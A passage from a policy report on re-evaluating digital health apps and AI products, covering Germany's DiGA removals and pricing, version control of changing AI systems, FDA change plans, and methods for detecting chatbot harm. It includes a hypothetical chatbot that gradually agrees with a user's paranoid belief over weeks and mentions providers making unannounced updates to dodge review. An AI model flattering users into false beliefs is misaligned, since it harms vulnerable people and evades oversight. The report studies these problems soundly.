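| MindDoc | Mental illness | Feb 2024 | 2025 | €0.17m | 850 |
| My Dose Coach | Metabolism | Jun 2024 | 2025, within 12 months | Under €5,000 | 10 at most |

My Dose Coach had about ten paying patients at most and left within a year, so a failed study is unlikely to be the only reason. CANKADO, ESYSTA and Rehappy also had very few users in their first year. A company with 20 patients has good reason to stop paying for a clinical study, whether or not its app works. Lack of demand is a much weaker explanation for the removal of M-sense Migräne and orthopy, which thousands of people activated.

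The insurers' own report partly supports a commercial explanation. Nine manufacturers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025, and some of them then left the scheme. Meskendahl and Bachmann assume that growing regulation is driving others out. But neither association gives a reason for any single removal, so their reports don't show how many of the 16 failed a study and how many gave up. The health ministry's draft ordinance, *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, 2025), would have BfArM publish the reasons for each removal, which would settle the question for future cases.

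The insurers' claim is true in a narrow sense, because a company that goes bankrupt halfway through a study has not proved a benefit either. This is enough for the funding decision, since BfArM does not need to know why the evidence is missing. It therefore avoids the kind of dispute that the FDA had with the makers of bevacizumab and Makena. But the 16 removals do not mean that researchers tested all 16 apps and found them useless.

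### Who pays while the evidence is missing

The expiry rule works better than the pricing rules around it. For the first 12 months the manufacturer sets the price alone. These prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077.40 and averaged €544. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, but the insurers may not negotiate until the trial is over. If the trial lasts longer than 12 months, they keep paying the manufacturer's price and claim the difference back later.

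That difference is usually large. The 40 prices settled so far by negotiation or arbitration average €227, down from an average of €552 for the same apps. GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that insurers have advanced €63 million in this way since 2020, which manufacturers are supposed to repay. Insurers spent another €56 million on high first-year prices and have no right to recover it. The apps that BfArM later removed account for nearly €8 million of unrecoverable first-year spending and more than €25 million in repayment claims that may never be met because companies are running out of money.

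BVMed objects that simple averages mislead, and that the insurers should weight prices by how often doctors prescribe each app. This is a fair point, because total spending of about €400 million on 1.6 million activations comes to roughly €250 each, far closer to the negotiated price than to €544. BVMed also wants the cost of the apps compared with total health spending. They cost just over €170 million in 2025, about 0.06% of the €279 billion that the statutory insurers spent in 2023. Parliament meant the scheme to help new digital products enter the market, so some of what the insurers call a subsidy was intentional.

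The original price of levidex, the most expensive app, also looks less extreme given that it bought a year's licence. The price fell from €2,077.40 to €247.81, which the insurers report as a cut of 88%, but the new price covers only 90 days. Four 90-day periods would cost about €991, so the price of a year's use fell by a little over half.

None of this helps with the removed apps, for which insurers paid full price without ever seeing proof of benefit. The worst case is sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine. BfArM listed it on trial in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later because, in its view, the manufacturer had not shown a positive effect. The manufacturer went to court, and a social court ordered BfArM in urgent proceedings to restore the app's trial listing. Insolvency proceedings against the company opened in February 2025, while the case was still running. Insurers went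 on paying €690 per prescription until January 2026, when a higher court's decision took the app off the list again. Insurers may be owed more than €10 million, which they will probably not recover.

The appeal therefore gave sinCephalea about 15 more months of funding. Under the law, the manufacturer bore the cost of missing evidence, but the court's temporary order moved that cost back to the insurers while the appeal lasted. Any scheme that relies on expiry has to settle in advance who pays during an appeal. It could, for instance, hold disputed payments in a separate account until the court decides.

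GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish trial listing. The AOK insurers, a large group within the statutory system, made the same demand in August 2026 and also called for an end to free pricing in the first year, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Ruf nach neuen Regeln für Finanzierung digitaler Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026). The app makers reply that most good apps get in through trials. Their argument is partly supported by the fact that 34 of the 48 permanent apps started that way. Some of those companies might have produced the same evidence without being paid first, but small ones might not have survived long enough.

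Most of the insurers' complaints concern the price during the trial, and a lower price would resolve them. GKV-Spitzenverband also wants the negotiated price to apply from the day of listing or, failing that, from the seventh month, as it does for drugs. If parliament changed only the price, unproven products could still reach patients, but insurers would pay a price that reflected the uncertainty about their benefit. The insurers have a stronger argument against trial listing itself. They report that some manufacturers advertise "clinically confirmed effectiveness" while their trial is still running, so patients who see the advertisement don't know that the product is still being tested.

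### Checking apps after they become permanent

Until recently the scheme focused on the trial and required little regular evidence afterwards. Rules in force since 1 February 2026 require manufacturers of permanently listed apps to measure how the apps perform in ordinary use. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that manufacturers must collect data for every quarter from the third quarter of 2026 and send the first set to BfArM by 15 April 2027. BfArM checks whether the figures are plausible and publishes them once an app has usage data for at least 200 people in a quarter.

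The data cover how long and how often patients use the app, how many give up, how satisfied they are and how healthy they feel. Under the ministry's draft, a patient on a 90-day app counts as having given up after three weeks without using it, even if they later return. Patients are asked about their health only once, in the last week of use, and answering is voluntary. There is no comparison group, and patients who left early because the app did nothing for them are less likely to answer. These figures may show that people have stopped using an app, but they are a poor way to find out whether it makes anyone better and would be even worse for detecting harm.

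Insurers and manufacturers both call the exercise disproportionate. In its draft, the ministry estimated that it would cost the whole industry €57,000 a year, plus €183,000 to set up. The annual cost works out to about €1,200 for each permanently listed app, which seems very low for continuous surveys and reports.

The results are also supposed to affect prices. According to Covington, German law has required since 1 January 2026 that at least 20% of an app's payment depend on its performance. But in October 2026 the app makers' association still described performance-based pay as applying only from 2027, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026). Either way, no payment in 2026 can have depended on the new measurements, because the first are not due until April 2027.

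Parliament has been working on other price cuts. The association says volume discounts have already been adopted for 2027. An earlier draft of the savings law set them at at least 2% from 3,000 uses a year and 30% from 100,000, according to an industry position paper, *Mengenstaffel § 134 SGB V*. Only one app, the weight-loss programme Oviva Direkt, passed 100,000 in 2025. Another proposal would reduce an app's price by the percentage of users who stop within 28 days. In October 2026 it was still an amendment to a bill. The association objects that some patients stop because they reach their goal early or go into hospital. Those are reasonable objections to the formula, but a product that most people abandon within a month should probably cost less.

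### How far expiry by default would carry

The German deadlines work better than NICE's old review dates because an app is due for removal if its manufacturer fails to submit evidence, whereas a treatment stayed if NICE missed a review. It makes sense to give the manufacturer the job of producing evidence, since it has the most to lose if none is submitted and is usually best placed to run a study. BfArM still has to judge the evidence and remove the app, but it does not have to build the case for removal from scratch.

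Removal was also easier because the apps had few users. The 16 removed apps had roughly 19,000 activations in total in their first years, while the whole scheme has had 1.6 million. No large group of patients went on television to defend them, as Dutch patients did for the Fabry drugs. Oviva Direkt, with 307,000 activations in 2025 alone, passed its trial, so nobody knows whether BfArM could have removed it. The sinCephalea case suggests that a manufacturer with enough at stake can delay removal by a year or more.

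The apps are also easier to test than most AI products. Some of them use AI, and the pricing agreement exempts apps whose main function depends on it from the usual price ceilings. But an app for one illness, which a patient typically uses for 90 days, can go through a single trial with a single main outcome. A general-purpose chatbot has no such outcome, and a company could prove that it helps with homework without learning anything about its effect on lonely adults. Removal also has a larger financial effect on the apps. All the statutory insurers pay for the apps listed in one directory, so removal cuts off a manufacturer's main source of income at once, whereas a chatbot sold by private subscription has no such payer to lose.

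BfArM removed these apps because their benefit was unproven, and a deadline suits that problem. While it waits for a study, a health system can tolerate two years of wasting money and some patients' time on a useless app, but not two years of paying for one that makes people suicidal. An app that passes faces no second deadline, so something else would have to trigger action if a harm first appeared in its fourth year.

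The closest match outside health care is a school authority that buys a narrow AI product, such as a reading tutor. It could write the German rule into the contract, which would then end after 24 months unless a comparative study showed that the product improves pupils' reading. The contract should also set a low price until then and stop payment during any appeal.

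## What is being reassessed when an AI system keeps changing

A school authority that gives a provider 24 months to show that its AI reading tutor works may have a different tutor by the end. If the provider replaces the underlying model in month ten and rewrites its instructions in month fifteen, a study that began in month three describes software that pupils no longer use. Drug reviewers rarely have this problem because a drug's molecule stays the same.

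The second premise of the argument for transfer, that reviewers can identify the AI product, therefore holds only if someone records what has changed.

### One name, several systems

In their report for NICE on AI in health care, Hill and colleagues call the basic difficulty "intervention instability" ("intervention" is the HTA term for whatever is under assessment). Systems that run on general-purpose models change routinely. A supplier may update the model, alter the documents it draws on, revise its instructions, adjust the safety controls or move the tool to a different point in a doctor's workflow. Any of these changes can affect results while the model's stated version number stays the same.

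Hill and colleagues therefore want NICE to assess the system-in-use, meaning the AI as a hospital has deployed it. Their proposed specification has eight parts. The last column of the table gives invented examples for an assistant that writes up medical appointments.

| Part | What it covers | A change that leaves the name alone |
|---|---|---|
| Core model | The general abilities | The developer substitutes a newer model |
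| Orchestration layer | The logic that coordinates instructions, rules, tools and calls to the model | The software starts merging two draft answers into one |
| Retrieval | Documents and data fetched while the system runs | A hospital adds ten years of old letters |
| Prompt templates | Standing instructions and examples | A new template asks for shorter notes |
| Safety filters | Limits on unsafe output | The provider relaxes a block on dosage advice |
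| Human supervision | Where people check or override the output | Notes file themselves unless a doctor objects |
| Intended users | Who the tool is for | Receptionists start using it |
| Integration points | Links to records and other software | The tool gains permission to send referrals |

Their example is a documentation assistant in two configurations. In the first, it drafts notes that clinicians must review, edit and sign, and it has no direct effect on orders, referrals or billing codes. In the second, the same underlying system fills in fields of the patient's record automatically, suggests follow-up, and may set off further steps unless someone overrides it. If the system transcribes a dose incorrectly, a doctor using the first configuration has a chance to catch the error before signing, whereas in the second the wrong number may already be in a field that other software reads.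 A study of the first would therefore be a poor guide to the safety of the second, although a purchaser might find both under one name in a catalogue.

This leads to two further problems, evidence decay and version ambiguity. Evidence decay occurs when a sound study loses its relevance because the system has changed since the researchers collected their data. Version ambiguity means that nobody can tell at what point a changed system has become a different one. A new scanner usually has a new model number, but a dozen small edits to an AI service's instructions and filters could matter more than an upgrade that the provider announces.

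Reviewers often can't even establish what an AI system was before it changed. Hill and colleagues cite a scan of generative AI technologies by the NIHR, which funds health research in England. Many of the scan's entries with a claimed clinical use did not specify the underlying model or algorithm.

### How much of this is new

HTA bodies have met parts of this problem before. The results of a redesigned hospital service depend on local staffing and on how closely each hospital follows the plan, so the intervention differs somewhat from one hospital to the next. Treatment pathways can also change while a drug stays the same. NICE may recommend a drug for one place in a sequence of treatments, and then newer drugs arrive before or after it, so the original comparison no longer describes the choice doctors face.

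Hill and colleagues accept that most of the difficulties they list are of this familiar kind. The distinctive one, in their view, is that the product itself changes, often in small steps and out of sight. They describe the resulting uncertainty as different in kind, which may be too strong, since a reorganised service also changes from within. The lack of visibility seems more important. Managers who reorganise a ward know they have done it, but a hospital may never find out that its supplier has edited an instruction on a remote server.

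The problem does not affect all AI. Hill and colleagues contrast the affected systems with a locally installed tool that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and answers yes or no. Its supplier updates it rarely and labels each version, so ordinary HTA methods should work for it.

*What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues, 2021), a literature review, gives good reasons for caution about freezing every AI product in this way. A locked algorithm gives the same answer to the same data, which makes it easier to assess but does not by itself make it safer. It can keep repeating errors it learned from outdated records. A freeze would also stop the provider from fixing faults, so reviewers need a way to follow a product while it changes.

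### Tying a recommendation to a version

Hill and colleagues propose that NICE should recommend a particular version, in a particular configuration, for a stated scope of use. Scope is the easiest of these to apply, because people can recognise a change in it without understanding the model. In their example, a triage system flags high-risk patients for a clinician to look at. Someone later reconfigures it to prioritise appointments by itself, or to let lower-risk patients bypass the clinician. The old recommendation then no longer covers what the system does.

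The version is much harder. Taken literally, a recommendation for a cloud service with monthly updates would expire twelve times a year, and NICE had trouble carrying out the occasional reviews it had already promised. Hill and colleagues therefore suggest a short list of changes that should always prompt a review:

- a new intended use or claim
- a different group of patients or a different setting
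- a larger role in care, or more autonomy
- a major new connection to other software
- a change to the safety measures

Signs of harm in actual use would prompt a review as well, whatever had or hadn't changed.

This list does not include a new core model. Later in the same report, Hill and colleagues give a broader set of possible triggers that includes updates to the model, its prompts and its data sources. A provider could replace the entire model without triggering a review under the short list, as long as it changed nothing else, whereas almost every update could oblige NICE to act under the broader one.

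Hill and colleagues, citing work by Aquino and colleagues on the regulation of adaptive AI, describe a dilemma in setting the threshold for review. Providers have a reason to make small, unannounced updates that avoid review if the threshold is too strict, while changes that affect patients go through without scrutiny if it is too loose. Hill and colleagues don't offer a threshold that avoids both problems, and they think it unrealistic to define every important change in advance.

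Part of the dilemma comes from using one rule to decide both which changes are recorded and which are reviewed. A provider could instead have one duty to record every change, however small, and another to submit to review when a change is on the list. Logging a change would be a small burden and would not by itself start a review, so providers would have less reason to hide changes, and hiding one could carry its own penalty. The log would also let reviewers respond to accumulated changes. Hill and colleagues point out that monthly updates may each look low-risk but over time alter a system's accuracy or how much clinicians rely on it.

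Both the provider and the clinic have to contribute to such a log, because each may make changes that the other doesn't know about. For example, the clinic may start using the triage tool for children, or the provider may change a filter. Hill and colleagues recommend contracts that state who watches for changes and who must start a review. This is sensible, but a contract doesn't help when both sides know about a change and wrongly consider it trivial.

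### Approving changes before they happen

American device regulation has more developed rules for products that change. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get specified future changes authorised along with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

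FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, which the agency's August 2025 reissue keeps. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will carry it out, and whether it will reach every device or only some sites. The *modification protocol* gives the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and how users will be told about the change. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks.

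If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer documents it and releases it without seeking a new authorisation. If the change fails a test or isn't in the plan, the manufacturer will probably need one. Breaking the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then seek a seizure or an injunction.

Changes permitted in advance must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Typical examples are retraining on more data of the same kind and accepting images from another make of scanner. Letting a note-taking tool send referrals would almost certainly not qualify.

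Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has been through the process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its update had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). The developers also compared how the two versions performed in subgroups of patients.

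Keeping the original targets prevents performance from declining gradually over many updates. If a plan required only that each update be no more than one percentage point worse than the version before it, twelve monthly updates could all pass while sensitivity fell from 90% to 78%. Any scheme that allows frequent updates should therefore set a fixed minimum.

So far, most manufacturers do not use a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices authorised in 2024, 28 of which had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where devices tend to perform a narrow task with a measurable right answer.

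A company that builds on another developer's general-purpose model has a more basic difficulty, because it can't list changes that the developer hasn't yet told it about. The FDA addressed this problem in a discussion paper in August 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the model. The agency asked how manufacturers might detect and respond to the developer's updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. A contract could require the developer to give notice and keep the old version running until the manufacturer has tested the new one.

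The paper also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device manufacturers to cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The law firm Katten says that monitoring after launch may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. So although change control plans have worked for devices with a narrow task, nobody yet knows whether they can work for an assistant that writes free text.

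### Model, product or use?

Outside health care, one general-purpose model can support thousands of products, from invoice translators to companion chatbots, and few of them have a defined use comparable to a medical indication. Reviewers could examine the model, the product or a particular use. Whichever they chose, a fault that appears only in long conversations with vulnerable users would be hard to detect.

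Suppose a man believes that his neighbours are spying on him, and over several weeks a chatbot gradually comes to agree. No single reply looks alarming. When a tester raises the same belief in a new conversation, the chatbot gently disputes it.

Reviewing the model would save work. If training has made the model too agreeable, one finding is relevant to every product that runs on it, and one repair might fix them all. But the fault may also depend on the product, which stores last week's conversation and supplies it to the model again, and which sets the age limit, if there is one. Reviewers who put single questions to the model would miss the fault. If they ran long conversations and found it, they still wouldn't know which products had it. People don't use an invoice translator for three-week conversations about the neighbours, so withdrawing the model would take the translator away from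 them without making them safer.

A review of the product would catch more, because it would include the chatbot's memory, instructions, safeguards and actual users, and one company is responsible for how they work together. The FDA's discussion paper takes the same approach to medical devices. But forty other companion apps might run on the same model and have the same fault. A review of one app would not cover the others, and the smallest may never have enough users for anyone to notice a pattern.

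In medicine, reviewers often judge a product separately for each use. The FDA ended bevacizumab's approval for breast cancer but kept its approvals for other cancers, and a chatbot review could likewise restrict companionship and leave homework help alone. This is in principle the most precise option. But a prescriber decides what a drug is for, whereas a teenager can go from asking for help with an essay to confiding in the chatbot without telling anyone. To enforce a restriction on companionship, the provider would have to infer the use from private conversations or rely on cruder measures, such as limits on age or conversation length.

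Decisions should probably be about the system-in-use, meaning the product together with the ways people actually use it. The model still matters because different products can run on the same one. When reviewers confirm a fault in one chatbot, the providers of other products on the same model should have to check for it, starting with those that store memories and allow long conversations. This requires a register of which product runs on which version of which model. The FDA's voluntary files would not be enough, since they would carry information from the model's developer to the regulator and device manufacturers, but a warning about a fault also has to reach the developer and everyone else who uses the model.

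Engineers can then narrow down the cause by replaying the same long conversations and changing one part at a time. If the fault disappears when they switch off the memory, the chatbot's provider can probably fix it alone. If it persists under different instructions, safeguards and memory settings, the model is more likely to be the cause, and its developer has to act. The fault may also come from an interaction between parts, in which case both companies need to make changes and each may use that as a reason to wait for the other.

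### Repair, rollback and fresh assessment

Easy updating can complicate review, but it also makes a harmful product much easier to fix. Merck could not alter rofecoxib to make it safer for the heart, whereas the provider of a centrally run chatbot can tighten a safeguard or restore last month's version within a day. Because a rollback is reversible, reviewers could reasonably ask for one on weaker evidence than they would need for a permanent withdrawal.

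The advantage is smaller for software that each hospital installs separately. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues report concerns that updates may be expensive for the clinics that bought the product, and that an outdated algorithm can be harder to deal with than a drug that has to be withdrawn. Even on central servers, a rollback restores only part of the earlier system. Connected software may have changed since then, and the old version may contain a security flaw that the update fixed.

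Showing that a repair works also takes much longer than releasing it. If the fault occurred in one long conversation in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 comparable conversations with no recurrence to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Simulated users can produce those conversations quickly, but the result is reliable only to the extent that they behave like people in distress.

Frequent repairs also let the provider answer any bad finding by saying that the version studied no longer exists. Sometimes this will be true and relevant, but a provider can't fairly dismiss last year's evidence of harm while still advertising last year's evidence of benefit. If an update changed the chatbot enough to make the evidence of harm obsolete, reviewers should ask whether the evidence of benefit still applies. The provider should also have to show which part changed and why that part caused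 the harm, since only the provider has the logs.

Whether a repaired version needs a fresh assessment depends on what the repair changed. A return to a version reviewers have already assessed, with the same uses and connections, needs only a check that nothing around it has changed. A repair that was in an approved change plan and meets the original pass marks needs only to be recorded. A new core model, a wider use or more autonomy needs a new assessment, which can focus on the uses the change affects.

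Changes to safeguards are awkward because they are among Hill and colleagues' automatic triggers for review and are also the changes a provider most needs to make quickly. An urgent fix should go out first and be reviewed afterwards. It still needs review because a filter that ends every conversation about despair would remove the fault but might also cut off people the chatbot was helping.

If the original tests missed a fault, they can't show that a repair has fixed it. Testers should first reproduce the fault in the old version, then run the same conversations on the new one. If they can't make the old version fail, a clean result from the new version is very weak evidence that the repair worked.

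## Detecting harm in use and tying it to the product

Testers can reproduce a fault only after somebody has noticed it. In the invented chatbot case, psychiatrists noticed it one patient at a time. The third premise of the argument for transfer is that reviewers can use observations like these to establish reliably that the product causes harm. Drug regulators have worked on this problem since the 1960s. Their methods are good at detecting reactions that rarely happen without the drug, but much worse at detecting a small rise in something common, such as suicide or mental illness.

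### How drug regulators find a signal

Most drug monitoring starts with spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer who suspects that a drug caused a reaction describes it to the regulator. Reviewers then ask whether the reaction began soon after the first dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and what else could explain it. In 1999 American health officials recommended suspending a new rotavirus vaccine after only 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in infants, most of whom fell ill within a week of a dose.

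Databases now hold millions of reports, far too many to read, so regulators also use disproportionality analysis. It compares how often a reaction turns up in reports on one drug with how often it turns up in reports on all the others. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that name both the drug and the reaction, and *b* is the number that name the drug with any other reaction. *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. If 30 of 1,000 reports on a drug mention liver failure, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports on all other drugs, the ratio is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6. If there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation, regulators often treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal, which is only a suspicion worth investigating.

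The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people take the drug, because it uses the other reports in place of that count. That would be an advantage for AI products, but the method needs a large shared database in which people report all sorts of reactions under standard names, and chatbots have nothing like it. Patients report pills that upset their stomachs, but hardly anyone would tell a regulator about a mildly annoying chatbot, so suicide would make up a large share of chatbot reports even if chatbots prevented more deaths than they caused. A single newspaper story could also raise a product's ratio overnight.

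A registry avoids some of this guesswork by enrolling people who receive a product and following them for years. In 2010 DePuy recalled its ASR artificial hip after registry data from England and Wales showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

Reviewers who check such data every week need sequential testing. If they applied the usual 5% significance test each week for a year, they would have nearly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check, which keeps that risk at 5% over the whole period. To use one, reviewers must know how many cases to expect, which they usually calculate by multiplying the number of people exposed by the normal rate of the illness.

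A chatbot's provider has a better record of exposure than any drug company. A regulator can count prescriptions but seldom learns whether patients took the tablets, while the provider can log the time and text of every message. But outsiders can't see those logs, and the provider doesn't know which users later went into hospital or died. Health services have that information but rarely know which patients used a chatbot. Even if somebody linked the two sets of records, accounts wouldn't match people one to one, because families share accounts and many people use several chatbots.

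A hospital that holds both kinds of record may not use them together. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which hospital patients need palliative care. The hospital's software called the model about 80,000 times a day and logged the number of calls. The monitoring team had no confirmed outcomes to compare with the predictions, so it watched for unusual changes in the risk scores and in the data going into the model. Such monitoring can't show whether patients came to harm, but it worked well for technical faults. The team found, for example, that the model was missing results from a heart test because the laboratory had changed the test's code. For the worst faults, the protocol required staff to stop using the tool until someone fixed it.

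### What providers must monitor and report in Europe

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, whose timetable legislators have been revising, make providers responsible for much of this work. Article 72 requires providers to monitor each system throughout its life, following a written plan. They must collect and analyse data on its performance, some of it from deployers, and check that it still complies with the Act.

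Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. It must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule would help reviewers who need to reproduce a failure in an old version, because an update could otherwise remove their evidence.

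A general-purpose chatbot mostly falls outside both articles. The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as hiring, education and credit. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries.

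Even where Article 73 applies, a provider must report an incident only if there is a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. This test works when a machine crushes a worker's hand. But when a chatbot user dies by suicide after months of depression, the provider may see no likely link. It may conclude the same about every other case it considers separately, even if its product has raised the overall suicide rate among users.

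### What incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor are public, and both rely heavily on news reports. They can establish that a type of failure has happened, and testers can try to reproduce a case that is described in detail. Neither source can show how often a type of failure happens, because nobody knows how many people used the product without trouble or how many failures journalists never reported.

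Media reports of chatbot harm illustrate the difficulty. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises 36 such cases that Chung and colleagues collected. Most of the people were male, and trouble began anywhere from less than 48 hours to months after they started using the chatbot. The reports named ChatGPT and Character AI most often, and severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. Adolescents may be at higher risk, but newspapers are also more likely to cover the death of a 16-year-old than that of a 50-year-old. ChatGPT would probably appear often in any such list because so many people use it.

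### An illustrative calculation: a 10% rise in suicides

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and their suicide rate is 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the world average. About 9,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or about 173 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some would have used it in their last days and told it how they felt. If the chatbot raised the rate by 10%, about 17 more people would die each week.

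A relative who reported a death couldn't know whether it was one of the 17. A transcript might show that the chatbot encouraged the person, which would be a grave fault and is the kind of evidence that matters in lawsuits over chatbots. But it couldn't prove that the person would otherwise have lived, and it wouldn't help anyone estimate the total.

The main obstacle to detecting the rise is that nobody knows the normal death rate for these users to within 10%. Chatbot users differ from the general population in age, sex and loneliness, and people in distress may be especially likely to seek out a chatbot. If reviewers knew the normal rate exactly and could count every death, they could detect the rise within a couple of months despite random variation. Over six weeks, they would expect 1,038 deaths and see about 1,142, a difference of more than three times the standard deviation of about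 32.

Reviewers therefore need a comparison group, preferably one that chance has assigned. The standard formula for the person-years needed in each of two equal groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. The two rates, r₁ and r₂, are 0.00009 and 0.000099 deaths per person per year. Putting them in gives:

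n = 7.85 × 0.000189 / 0.000009² ≈ 18.3 million

The study would therefore need about 18 million person-years in each group, with around 1,650 deaths in one and 1,810 in the other. No university could run a study that large, but the provider could come close, because software companies often release a change to a random share of users first. If it gave a new safeguard to half of its 100 million users and that safeguard cut suicides by about 10%, the two groups would reach the required size in four to five months. The provider would still have to find out who had died and justify withholding the safeguard from the other half. Withholding it is easier to justify when the company can't release it to everyone at once.

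The required size also falls steeply if the harm is concentrated. Suppose that all 900 extra deaths a year occur among the one million heaviest users, and that their normal rate is also 9 per 100,000. Their rate would then be 99 per 100,000, and the same formula gives about 10,500 person-years in each group. This estimate is rough because the formula is less accurate with so few deaths, and heavy users probably have a higher normal rate. Still, a record of who uses the product for hours a day may help reviewers more than data on millions more ordinary users.

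### Company figures on users in distress

The best-known rates of distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Among 100 million users | Among 800 million users |
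|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 | 1.2 million |

If the chatbot in the illustration had the same rates, about 150,000 users would show signs of suicidal planning each week, almost 900 times the number who died. These users might have been just as distressed without the product. A chatbot that people trusted with their worst thoughts, and that responded well, could have a higher rate of users showing these signs than a dangerous one.

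The rates are also sensitive to the method of detection, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 0.15% of users actually show suicidal signs, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. For every 100,000 users, it would flag 135 correctly and 100 wrongly. A detector that flagged users slightly more readily could raise the published rate by half with no change in the users. There is also no clear standard for checking the chatbot's replies, since the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

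*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI was distorting users' beliefs or actions. It found severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and evidence that such distortion had occurred in 0.048%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, those shares would be 76,000 and 48,000 conversations. These figures are closer to a measure of harm than a count of distressed users is. But one person can have many conversations, so the figures don't show how many people were affected and can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

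OpenAI published its first report on teenage users in October 2026. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The average is reassuring about the typical teenager, but the worrying cases would be in the 2%. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a similar group that saw no reminder, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway.

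Alerts to parents could help detect individual crises. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers had discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts without setting off an alert. OpenAI replied that the feature can take hours to activate and that most tests had probably finished by then, 凤凰网 reports. The testers' organisation answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. This sample is too small to estimate how often alerts fail, but it shows that parents shouldn't take the absence of an alert as a sign that their child is safe. OpenAI's staff don't make up for missed alerts either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot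 keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

### Studies that test whether chatbots cause harm

Few studies have directly tested whether AI products cause harm. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) cites a randomised trial that compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without one. The trial could therefore show whether voice was worse than text, but not whether using a chatbot in either way was worse than not using one.

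*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include such a group. For three weeks, its 183 participants either chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, or played games. The chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). People who wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with others. But the researchers didn't randomise how human it seemed, so this pattern may reflect differences between the people.

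The result is good evidence against a large average effect over three weeks. With two equal groups, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is fairly big. It could easily miss a smaller difference, and it has almost no chance of detecting psychosis that affects one user in several thousand.

Researchers who can't randomise people can match chatbot users with similar non-users. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) takes a quasi-experimental approach to social media data. But people don't post everything that matters, so matching can miss, for example, that someone took up a companion app in the same week their marriage ended.

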